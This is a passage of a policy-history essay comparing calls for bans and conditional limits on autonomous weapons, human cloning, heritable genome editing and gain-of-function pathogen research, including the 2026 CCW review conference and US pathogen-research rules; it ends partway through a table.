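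The campaign's second ban depends on a stronger version of the dignity argument, which holds that using sensors to process people in order to attack them is dehumanizing no matter who supervises it. Anyone who believes this would find such a weapon unacceptable under any conditions, and would think that a duty of human control alone permits something seriously wrong. Logically, the first ban adds little, because a duty to control every weapon already rules out weapons that nobody can control. The second ban is therefore the main substantive difference between the campaign's proposal and Rosert and Sauer's.

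Spelling out the first ban still has practical benefits. Governments would judge their own compliance, and "meaningful" is vague enough that most could say they met the standard. Naming forbidden features, such as the ability to change targets without approval, gives other states something more definite to object to. A ban is also easier to explain to voters. Stop Killer Robots (2019) cited a poll in ten European countries in which about three-quarters of respondents wanted their governments to work towards one.

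Landmines offer a partial precedent for the second ban. An anti-personnel mine also attacks a person without anyone deciding to attack that person, and most states have outlawed such mines while still allowing anti-vehicle mines. But distinguishing between targeting people and targeting equipment is awkward, because a drone that recognizes tanks and kills the crews inside could be legal, while one that recognizes the same soldiers after they climb out would be illegal. American lawyers made much the same complaint about the proposed laser ban. The distinction would also be hard to enforce for drones, because the legal and illegal ones could be identical apart from their software.

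### What the counts of supporting states measure

In March 2020, the campaign listed 30 states as supporting a ban. Most were in the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Rosert and Sauer thought this was too little support to move negotiations out of the CCW. In theory, about a third of all states, including influential ones, must adopt a new norm before others start to follow. No government had taken the lead, as Canada had on landmines.

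In November 2026 the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. That is more than three times the earlier count of states that supported a ban, but the two figures count different demands. A binding instrument could consist entirely of conditions, and a government could want one while opposing any ban on weapons that target people. The 98 may also include states that are only open to negotiating an instrument. The campaign's headline says that they "support" one, but Jurist, a legal news site, describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

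Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) reported that nearly 100 states had acknowledged the importance of human control over the use of force. This third figure is easy to confuse with the 98, but a government can acknowledge that importance without wanting any treaty.

The coalition's membership is better evidence that support has grown. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer observed that states in the Global South had failed to ally with Western ones. By November 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama were jointly proposing treaty negotiations.

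### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons finished its work in September 2026 with a report that Løvold considered heavily watered down. Human Rights Watch also thought the report understated the group's progress, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide whether to start them.

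Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Once talks began, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening, Løvold reports, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". Another draft sentence suggested that the protocol would mostly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

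Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. The next version had binding and non-binding "elements", without that presumption. Before dawn on Saturday, delegates also dropped the word "negotiate" and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

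The final mandate requires the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Both steps need consensus, so a single state could block either.

The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Russian argument is partly right, because the laws of war apply to every weapon, but most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. According to Løvold, delegates also heard that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

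Russia reportedly objected to "restrictions" as well as "prohibitions", so it would probably have vetoed a mandate to negotiate conditions even if the campaign had followed Rosert and Sauer's advice and dropped the word "ban". The two-tier demand may have helped hold a broad majority together, but it did not persuade the states whose consent the CCW requires.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, viewed the outcome more favorably than the campaigners did. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says the next two years should establish which weapons can be banned by law and which can be regulated. This is the two-tier approach, although the mandate no longer includes the wording for it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that it fell short of the binding deal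 Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for that year.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set no clear path to a binding treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate such a treaty immediately. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, chair of the AI safety organization, urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard".

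Moving the talks out of the convention, as Canada did for landmines, looks more realistic than it did in 2020, because there are now more supporting states and a group of governments willing to lead. The convention does not require consensus, so states could adopt the majority voting that Rosert and Sauer preferred, but those that benefit from a veto would resist losing it. A treaty made elsewhere could include both bans, though it would probably start without the United States and Russia, whose weapons worry the campaigners most.

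### What armies bought and used in the meantime

Governments have spent money on these weapons throughout the talks. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years, but it delivered only hundreds in that time. Such purchases are limited evidence of spending on autonomous weapons, because a drone that flies itself may still need a person to choose its target. Under American policy, most new weapons that select and attack targets by themselves must already pass a review by senior officials. The Pentagon set this conditional limit and can change it without anyone else's approval.

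Confirmed cases of machines choosing whom to attack are rare. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, but the investigators did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone on its own. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can complete an attack after an operator has picked the target, even if the signal is jammed in the last seconds of flight. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armies have deployed drones able to strike independently in a few cases, but not widely. If they are right, a ban might still come before the weapons are in general use, but unlike blinding lasers, which were mostly hypothetical, these weapons have already been deployed.

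A ban on autonomous weapons might not cover software that recommends targets to people. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli officers who said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target in Gaza that a system called Lavender had suggested. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because a person approved each strike, but 20 seconds left little time for meaningful control. Stop Killer Robots has since widened its work to cover AI systems that help to choose targets, but its main goal is still a treaty on autonomous weapons.

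## Why did wide agreement against cloning babies produce no binding treaty?

No government at the United Nations defended cloning babies, but governments disagreed over whether a treaty should also ban using the same technique to create embryos for research. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, thinking that nearly every country could accept one. After almost four years of talks, the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, and fewer than half of its members voted for it.

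### One technique with two uses

To clone an animal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. If the egg starts to divide, it becomes an embryo with almost exactly the same genes as the animal that supplied the body cell. Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would implant a cloned embryo in a womb so that it could grow into a baby. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists instead take stem cells from the embryo when it is a few days old, which destroys it. They hope to use these cells to grow tissue that a patient's immune system will accept because it carries the patient's own genes.

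Reproductive and research cloning begin with the same step. Many people see a large moral difference between the two uses, but those who think human life begins with the embryo do not. Langlois (2017) points out in *The global governance of human cloning* that, in their view, research cloning is already reproductive.

### Who wanted which ban

Religious and anti-abortion groups wanted states to ban cloning for research as well as for producing babies. *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, published by C-Fam, a Catholic group that lobbies at the UN, reports critics' view that only a ban on the whole procedure would be ethical or practical. Licences and inspections could not meet their objection, because even a well-run laboratory would destroy embryos. Some governments also gave secular reasons. Nigeria warned that research would need millions of embryos and that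 women in poor countries would end up supplying the eggs.

Science academies wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended such a ban because reproductive cloning was dangerous for mothers and children, and suggested reviewing the ban within five years. In September 2003 more than 60 academies jointly urged the UN to ban reproductive cloning and leave research cloning legal. Patient groups agreed because they hoped research cloning would lead to treatments for conditions such as diabetes and Parkinson's disease, and they thought licensing was enough to deal with its risks.

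The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that supports abortion rights, took a third position, calling for a permanent ban on reproductive cloning but a moratorium on research cloning. It worried about a trade in women's eggs and about research that could make it easier to design children, and thought regulation should come before the research.

These demands fit the idea that groups ask for a ban when they think no precaution would be enough. The groups were all addressing the same technique in the same venue, and their views on embryos largely predict what they asked for. The Center is a partial exception, since it wanted to halt research cloning but didn't share the religious groups' view of the embryo. But it asked for a pause, which makes sense if regulation could in principle resolve its concerns.

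### Four years of talks

France and Germany had both outlawed research cloning at home. They left it out of their proposed treaty against cloning babies because they did not expect states to agree on it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. They hoped that the United States, which wanted a ban on both, would state its objections and then let the narrower treaty pass. By early 2002 the United States was lobbying against it. By autumn 2002 about 40 countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning, enough to prevent a consensus, and delegates postponed the decision for a year.

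Early in 2003, Germany's own parliament turned against the proposal and told the government to change its position, because many members thought the treaty would indirectly approve research that Germany prohibited. Some countries suggested a full ban worded so that Britain, China and others that allowed research cloning could still sign, but the United States refused.

By October 2003 the Assembly's legal committee had two drafts. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries proposed negotiating a ban on all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including Britain, China and Japan, proposed a two-tier approach that would require every member to ban reproductive cloning and to control research cloning through a ban, a moratorium or laws regulating it. On paper this required more of governments than the Franco-German plan, which had ignored research cloning. But it named regulation as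 an acceptable choice, which made it harder for opponents of research cloning to sign.

Neither draft came to a vote. On 6 November Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter for two years. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, Belgium supported the delay because it thought a vote on either draft would be divisive. Uganda belonged to the Organization but had co-sponsored the full ban, and it argued that the issue could not wait.

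According to the Center's history, the full-ban side had the votes to start negotiations on its own terms. That may have been true in the committee, where one changed vote would have defeated the postponement. But when the United States and Costa Rica tried to reverse the postponement in the full Assembly a month later, they settled for shortening it to one year. Aschwanden reported in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* that they had apparently concluded they could not win.

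In November 2004 delegates gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration, which Italy drafted. In committee on 18 February 2005, Belgium tried to focus the text on reproductive cloning. An amendment to single out reproductive cloning in the main text failed by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions. Another amendment, which quoted an earlier UNESCO declaration in the preamble saying that practices such as reproductive cloning violate human dignity, passed with 47 states voting against it, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Those states did not want the declaration to treat reproductive cloning as the only problem, though presumably few of them disagreed with the quoted statement.

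The committee approved the declaration by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 states were absent. Some accounts give higher totals in favour, partly because seven states said afterwards that they had meant to vote yes. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists all seven. Even with their votes, only 91 of the 191 members would have supported the declaration.

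The declaration asks states to outlaw human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let a government allow research cloning if it decided this was compatible with human dignity. Russia supported the text in committee while hoping that states would leave room for research. Britain voted no because others could read the text as a call for a total ban.

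### Did the wide ban block the narrow one?

Singapore's delegate told the committee that everyone wanted to ban reproductive cloning and that those who opposed medical research had "hijacked" this concern. The record mostly supports him. The countries that wanted a full ban on cloning had no objection to outlawing reproductive cloning, so a treaty limited to it would have met little resistance if they had accepted it as a first step. Instead they withheld their support to get a wider ban, and neither treaty was adopted.

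Opponents of all human cloning believed that a treaty that banned implanting cloned embryos but did not mention research would give research cloning international approval. They thought it could even require laboratories to destroy embryos, because it would outlaw the only way of letting them live. They also had a tactical reason to object. Almost everyone opposed cloning babies, but far fewer people opposed research cloning, so governments that had dealt with the first might never have returned to the second. Campaigners rejected a weak cluster munitions protocol in 2011 for a similar reason, but they already had a stricter treaty to protect, and opponents of cloning did not.

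Supporters of a full ban also thought a partial ban would be hard to enforce. If laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, a doctor might secretly implant one, and no decent government would then force the woman to have an abortion. Research cloning would also improve the technique for making cloned embryos, which reproductive cloning needs too. The argument about technique is hard to answer. The argument about enforcement is weaker, because governments can inspect licensed laboratories and count their embryos, while a full ban would still require them to find secret laboratories. A DNA test could also match a cloned child to the donor, which would be fairly strong evidence against the doctor.

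Supporters of research cloning are partly responsible for the lack of a binding treaty. The Center reports that they went from backing a treaty that did not address such cloning to backing one that explicitly allowed it, and that some threatened to boycott any talks on restricting it. They would have lost little by returning to the original Franco-German wording, but by then the German parliament no longer supported it.

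Countries' votes at the UN also matched their own laws poorly. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed cloning rules in 30 countries. The table compares some of its findings with UN voting records.

| Country | Research cloning at home, 2004 | Postpone the talks? (2003) | Adopt the declaration? (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Legal with a licence | Yes | No |
| Belgium | Legal | Yes | No |
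| France | Illegal | Yes | No |
| Germany | Illegal | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Illegal | Abstained | No |
| Norway | Illegal | No | No |
| Spain | Illegal | No | No |
| United States | No federal law | No | Yes |

Several countries that had banned research cloning voted against asking others to do so. Norway saw no merit in a nonbinding text, and Canada thought the vote would deepen the division. Spain had co-sponsored the full ban in 2003 but elected a different government in 2004. The United States was asking other countries to adopt a rule that Congress had not passed.

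France and Germany could have taken their treaty to a separate conference, as Canada did with landmines, and let willing states join. But most of those states already had national laws against reproductive cloning. The treaty would have been most useful in countries without rules, and a separate conference would not have made those countries attend. Europe also already had a treaty among willing states.

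### What governments did without a UN treaty

In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, adopted a binding protocol against creating a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol does not define "human being". The Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean someone who has been born, which leaves research cloning legal, and other members could read it more strictly. Leaving the term undefined let European governments avoid the disagreement over research cloning that later defeated the UN talks. But the protocol's coverage was limited, since only 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified it by 2016, and Britain and Germany were not among them.

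National laws went further. None of the 30 countries in Pattinson and Caulfield's survey permitted reproductive cloning, though a few had no rule on it. Israel and Russia had imposed moratoriums instead of permanent bans. The countries were much more divided on research cloning, which was not permitted in 17 and was legal or possibly legal in the other 13. By 2007, more than 50 countries had outlawed human cloning, according to the United Nations University. The university's report, *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*, argued that so many similar laws were strong evidence of a customary rule, which can bind states without a treaty. But it also warned that an international court might find reproductive cloning legal in a country that had not banned it.

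Britain offers the clearest example of combining a ban with a conditional limit, since it prohibits reproductive cloning but licenses cloning for research. Under a 1990 law, anyone who creates or keeps a human embryo in a laboratory needs a licence. In a case brought by an anti-abortion group, a judge ruled in November 2001 that this law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilization. Within weeks, Parliament passed a separate act that made implanting a cloned embryo a crime, with up to ten years in prison. Britain's highest court later decided that the 1990 law had covered cloned embryos all along. In 2004 the regulator issued its first licence for research cloning. Nobody is known to have used the licensing system as cover for reproductive cloning, although few laboratories have applied for licences.

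The US Congress reached the same deadlock as the UN. The House of Representatives passed a full ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not. Senators who wanted to ban only reproductive cloning also failed to pass their bill, and the House rejected a similar one in 2007. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to a full ban, complained that even under a strongly anti-abortion administration, the country had no cloning ban and no limits on privately funded embryo research. Some states have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration has also maintained since 1998 that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, which in practice it would not give.

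UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, tried to revive the treaty. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, reports that an expert group recommended a convention in 2008, withdrew the idea in 2009 and brought it back in 2010. Germany and Brazil called it premature, and one of the experts asked why they had thought the time was right in 2001. UNESCO dropped the question in 2011. Its experts again called for a binding ban in 2015, and government representatives were more receptive, but nobody began drafting one.

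### Why there are no confirmed cloned births

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never let anyone test her DNA. Some doctors have also claimed cloned embryos or pregnancies without proof. No one has produced evidence of a cloned child, though one could exist in secret because it would look like any other child.

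Law is unlikely to be the main thing that has stopped people from cloning babies. When Clonaid made its announcement, many countries had no law against reproductive cloning, and several of those in the 2004 survey still had none, so a determined team could have worked there.

The technique was a much bigger obstacle. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. With cells from adult monkeys, they used 42 surrogates, and neither of the two babies born survived for long. Someone cloning an adult human at that success rate would need dozens of women willing to risk pregnancy for a child who would probably die. Scientists first obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo only in 2013. A South Korean team had claimed to do so in 2004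 but had fabricated its results.

Demand for human cloning is low but not zero. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm instead. But people pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone their dogs, and some of them would probably want human cloning if it were as safe and legal. Laws against it may matter more as the technique improves, because they keep reputable clinics from offering it.

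Gene editing offers a rough test of these explanations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese health regulations already forbade implanting such embryos, and he later went to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally. But editing an embryo was much easier than cloning one, and the births came only six years after scientists introduced the CRISPR editing method. This suggests that technical difficulty had done more than the rules to prevent reproductive cloning.

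### Moratoriums on heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the genes of sperm, eggs or embryos and then starting a pregnancy, so that the changes can pass to later generations. Treatments that edit other cells in a patient's body, such as blood cells, do not cause changes that can be inherited.

Scientists were discussing limits before He Jiankui's experiment. In 2015 an international summit called heritable editing "irresponsible" until its safety was better understood and society broadly agreed on it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. A 2017 report from the US National Academies called for neither a moratorium nor a ban, and instead described conditions under which doctors might one day use it for serious diseases, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements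 Cut It?* reports that the German Ethics Council noticed a subtle shift in such statements, from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known. The requirements could be the same under both wordings, but the second makes approval the expected outcome.

In March 2019, four months after He Jiankui's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. They suggested that countries allow no heritable editing for about five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home. Research could continue on embryos that would not be implanted. Like France and Germany's 2001 proposal on cloning, this one restricted reproduction but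 not research, and it did not require opponents of embryo research to sign a treaty.

In May 2025 two scientific societies and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, went further and called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing, though their statement has no legal force. ISCT (2025), one of the societies, cited the lack of evidence that such editing is safe, the small number of patients who would need it, and the absence of ethical agreement. In a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Bruce Levine, who chairs ISCT's ethics committee, said they wanted something "pretty unequivocal".

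Most gene-editing companies would lose little from the moratorium their industry called for, because they develop treatments for existing patients. Executives had argued as early as 2015 that a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against their products, though their safety concerns may still be sincere. In November 2025 the three groups repeated the call in response to commercial efforts to promote heritable editing (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

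In June 2026 The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported that researchers had used base editing, a newer method that is often better than earlier CRISPR techniques, on human embryos. The editing corrected some mutations and created others, according to the headline of a Chemical & Engineering News article that ISCT listed. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for enforceable international rules in the medical journal *JAMA* that October.

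Others want to reconsider the case for prohibition. Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional objection to heritable changes, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Caplan was among the experts who briefed UN delegates on cloning in February 2002. Reversibility would weaken the objection that an edit binds every later generation. It would help the first child less, since that child could be harmed before anyone noticed the mistake.

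As of November 2026, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, but withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. South African law bans reproductive cloning, but experts disagree about whether the ban covers heritable editing. At a national meeting in October 2026, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should extend to editing, which would require the government to justify any restriction.

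Even a law that allowed embryo editing might not lead to edited babies soon if it required proof of safety. Doctors can test a few cells from an embryo, but the rest may carry different edits or none, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Unless researchers find another way to check, requiring proof that every cell was edited correctly would amount to a ban. This would affect few couples, because IVF with genetic testing already lets most carriers of serious disorders choose an embryo without the disorder.

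## Why did scientists split over pausing gain-of-function research, and what did governments do?

In a July 1974 letter, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had recently worked out how to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA, and nobody knew whether an altered bacterium could spread disease. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, and its lead author, Paul Berg, had already put off an experiment of his own. The halt had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it.

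The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous to attempt. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them within three years, as experience suggested that the risks were small.

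Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model because the pause ended in rules that let the field grow. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The people who asked for the pause wanted to use the technique and expected the pause to be short, and safety research could answer most of their questions. The organizers also made agreement easier by leaving ethics and biological weapons off the agenda.

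The guidelines have only ever been a condition of funding. NIH (2026) describes them as a term of its awards, so a company with no NIH money can ignore them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further in 1977 with an ordinance that covered everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the guidelines to all biological hazards, but they would still bind only the institutions NIH funds.

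### The bird-flu dispute

Gain-of-function research of concern means experiments expected to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. The dispute over it began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. H5N1 has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. NIH had helped fund both projects.

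In December 2011, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Berg's group had halted work because they were unsure it was safe, whereas the flu researchers were confident in theirs and mainly wanted time to explain it. In March the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them.

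The planned 60-day halt lasted a year because the researchers chose to wait until governments had set conditions. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they ended the halt in January 2013 and that the US government issued new policies a month later. One policy set out when the health department would fund such H5N1 experiments.

The Dutch government instead used export controls, telling Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal. This restricted what he could publish but not which experiments he could do. He applied under protest, got the licence and then challenged the requirement in court. He lost in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

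### Two statements in the summer of 2014

The argument restarted after a series of accidents in American government laboratories. In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, and the CDC admitted that it had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1.

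On 14 July, 18 scientists and other experts calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had produced a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer alternatives. They proposed a process like Asilomar. More than 300 people eventually signed, including many epidemiologists, public health researchers and biologists from other fields. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, were two of the most prominent.

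A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied within weeks. Its members were mostly virologists and microbiologists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They said laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely, and that good facilities and training protected the public better than limits on which experiments scientists could do. They also rejected the comparison with Asilomar, because recombinant DNA had been almost unregulated in 1974, while pathogen research already had extensive rules.

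The first group therefore asked for a moratorium and the second for conditional limits, most of which already existed. Professional interest explains some of this split. A halt would have stopped Fouchier and Kawaoka's main line of research but affected Lipsitch very little. The critics had interests too, since money withdrawn from flu experiments might have gone to other areas of public health. And some virologists opposed the experiments, notably Simon Wain-Hobson, who had worked on HIV.

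The groups also disagreed about the benefits. Supporters expected the experiments to show which mutations in wild viruses deserved attention, and to help with vaccines. Critics replied that health officials collect too few animal samples, and too slowly, for a list of mutations to give much warning. They thought safer methods could supply most of what vaccine makers needed. Harvard Chan School's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022) describes much the same division eight years later.

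Scientists for Science also argued that the benefits of basic research are often unexpected, so nobody can weigh them accurately in advance. This is true, but it can support either side, depending on who has the burden of proof. The uncertainty makes approval nearly impossible if researchers must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it allows almost all research if critics must show the opposite.

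### How likely is an accident?

In December 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, then director of what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, estimated in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that a laboratory doing this research had between about a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic in a given year. American records showed four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start widespread transmission, which earlier modelling had put at 5% to 60%.

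They assumed that such a pandemic could kill from about 20 million to 1.4 billion people, depending mostly on how lethal the virus was. The expected toll was therefore 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these averages did not apply to his work. His laboratory had been built for this research, and his staff were vaccinated, worked with sealed equipment and had antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan. After allowing for these precautions, he concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which is over three million times less likely than the lower estimate.

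Most of the gap comes from two assumptions. The first is that the record of all high-containment laboratories is a good guide to the risk at one of the best. Fouchier was right that it may not be, although a rule has to cover the worse laboratories as well. The second is that precautions fail independently. If a laboratory has five precautions and each fails one time in ten, all five fail together only once in 100,000 times if the failures are unrelated. But a single mistake can defeat several at once. The laboratory that received the CDC's contaminated flu sample thought it had a mild virus, so it had no reason to take special precautions against a more dangerous one. Fouchier's figure depends on a long chain of safeguards failing independently, and there was little evidence that they did.

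Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has a weakness, because its upper figure requires a virus that is both very contagious and about as lethal as H5N1 seems to be in known human cases. Fouchier pointed out that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread well between people, and may become less deadly as it adapts.

Neither calculation includes lives that the research might save. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a natural pandemic that kills 20 million people, or an expected 200,000 deaths a year. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, one laboratory would have to reduce that toll by 1% to justify a year's work. At the high end, even preventing all natural pandemics would not justify the work. So people who agree about the benefits could still reasonably disagree about a moratorium.

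### Groups that formed or grew after Covid

The Covid pandemic brought many more people into the argument, partly because some suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American money. Others think the evidence points to an animal origin, and the question is still open. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the federal advisory board proposed reviewing research on very contagious pathogens even if they were not especially lethal, because Covid had done far more damage than Ebola despite killing a much smaller share of the people it infects.

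Biosafety Now, which Ebright founded with Justin Kinney of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and others, campaigns for fewer high-containment laboratories and much stricter rules. Ebright has also backed a Senate bill to create an independent board that could block federal funding for risky research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has mostly asked for better conditions on research, such as clearer definitions, review of more pathogens, and oversight that covers private work.

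This looks like the pattern Stroup and Wong predict, in which the established organization asks for less. But Inglesby already led the center when he argued for a moratorium in 2014, so its standing can't be the whole explanation. No review system covered most of these experiments then. Once one existed, he could ask the government to improve it. The center's staff also disagree among themselves. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and senior scholar there, has been much more worried about rules that obstruct useful research.

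### What the US government restricted

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. This was close to what the Cambridge Working Group had requested three months earlier, though recent lab accidents might have prompted the government to act anyway. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited gain-of-function research as something society had paused.

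The pause did not cover routine testing of natural viruses, and agencies could exempt work they thought urgent for public health or national security. It initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them.

In May 2016, after a long risk assessment, the advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a framework under which a health department panel would review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. By 2022 the panel had reviewed only three projects, partly because few scientists propose such work and partly because the framework left out pathogens that researchers altered for surveillance or vaccine development. The panel also saw only the projects that the funding agency referred to it, so an agency that wanted to support a project could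 decide that it did not need a review.

The Biden administration tried to fix this in May 2024. The new policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and also covered threats to crops and livestock, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal. In Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gives the policy an A minus but complains about secrecy, and researchers who had worried about losing useful studies were also largely optimistic. Both sides of the 2014 dispute were briefly fairly satisfied with a conditional limit.

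The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it. According to the University of Maine's summary of the response, NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else until a new policy was ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) put further White House instructions into effect in June.

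The suspension covered much more than the experiments that had started the dispute. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic.

| Date | What the government or researchers restricted | Kind of rule | Did it stop privately funded work? |
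|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Experiments on the transmission of H5N1 | Voluntary moratorium | Only if the researchers had promised to stop |
| October 2014 | Federal funding for some flu, SARS and MERS experiments | Moratorium with exemptions | No |
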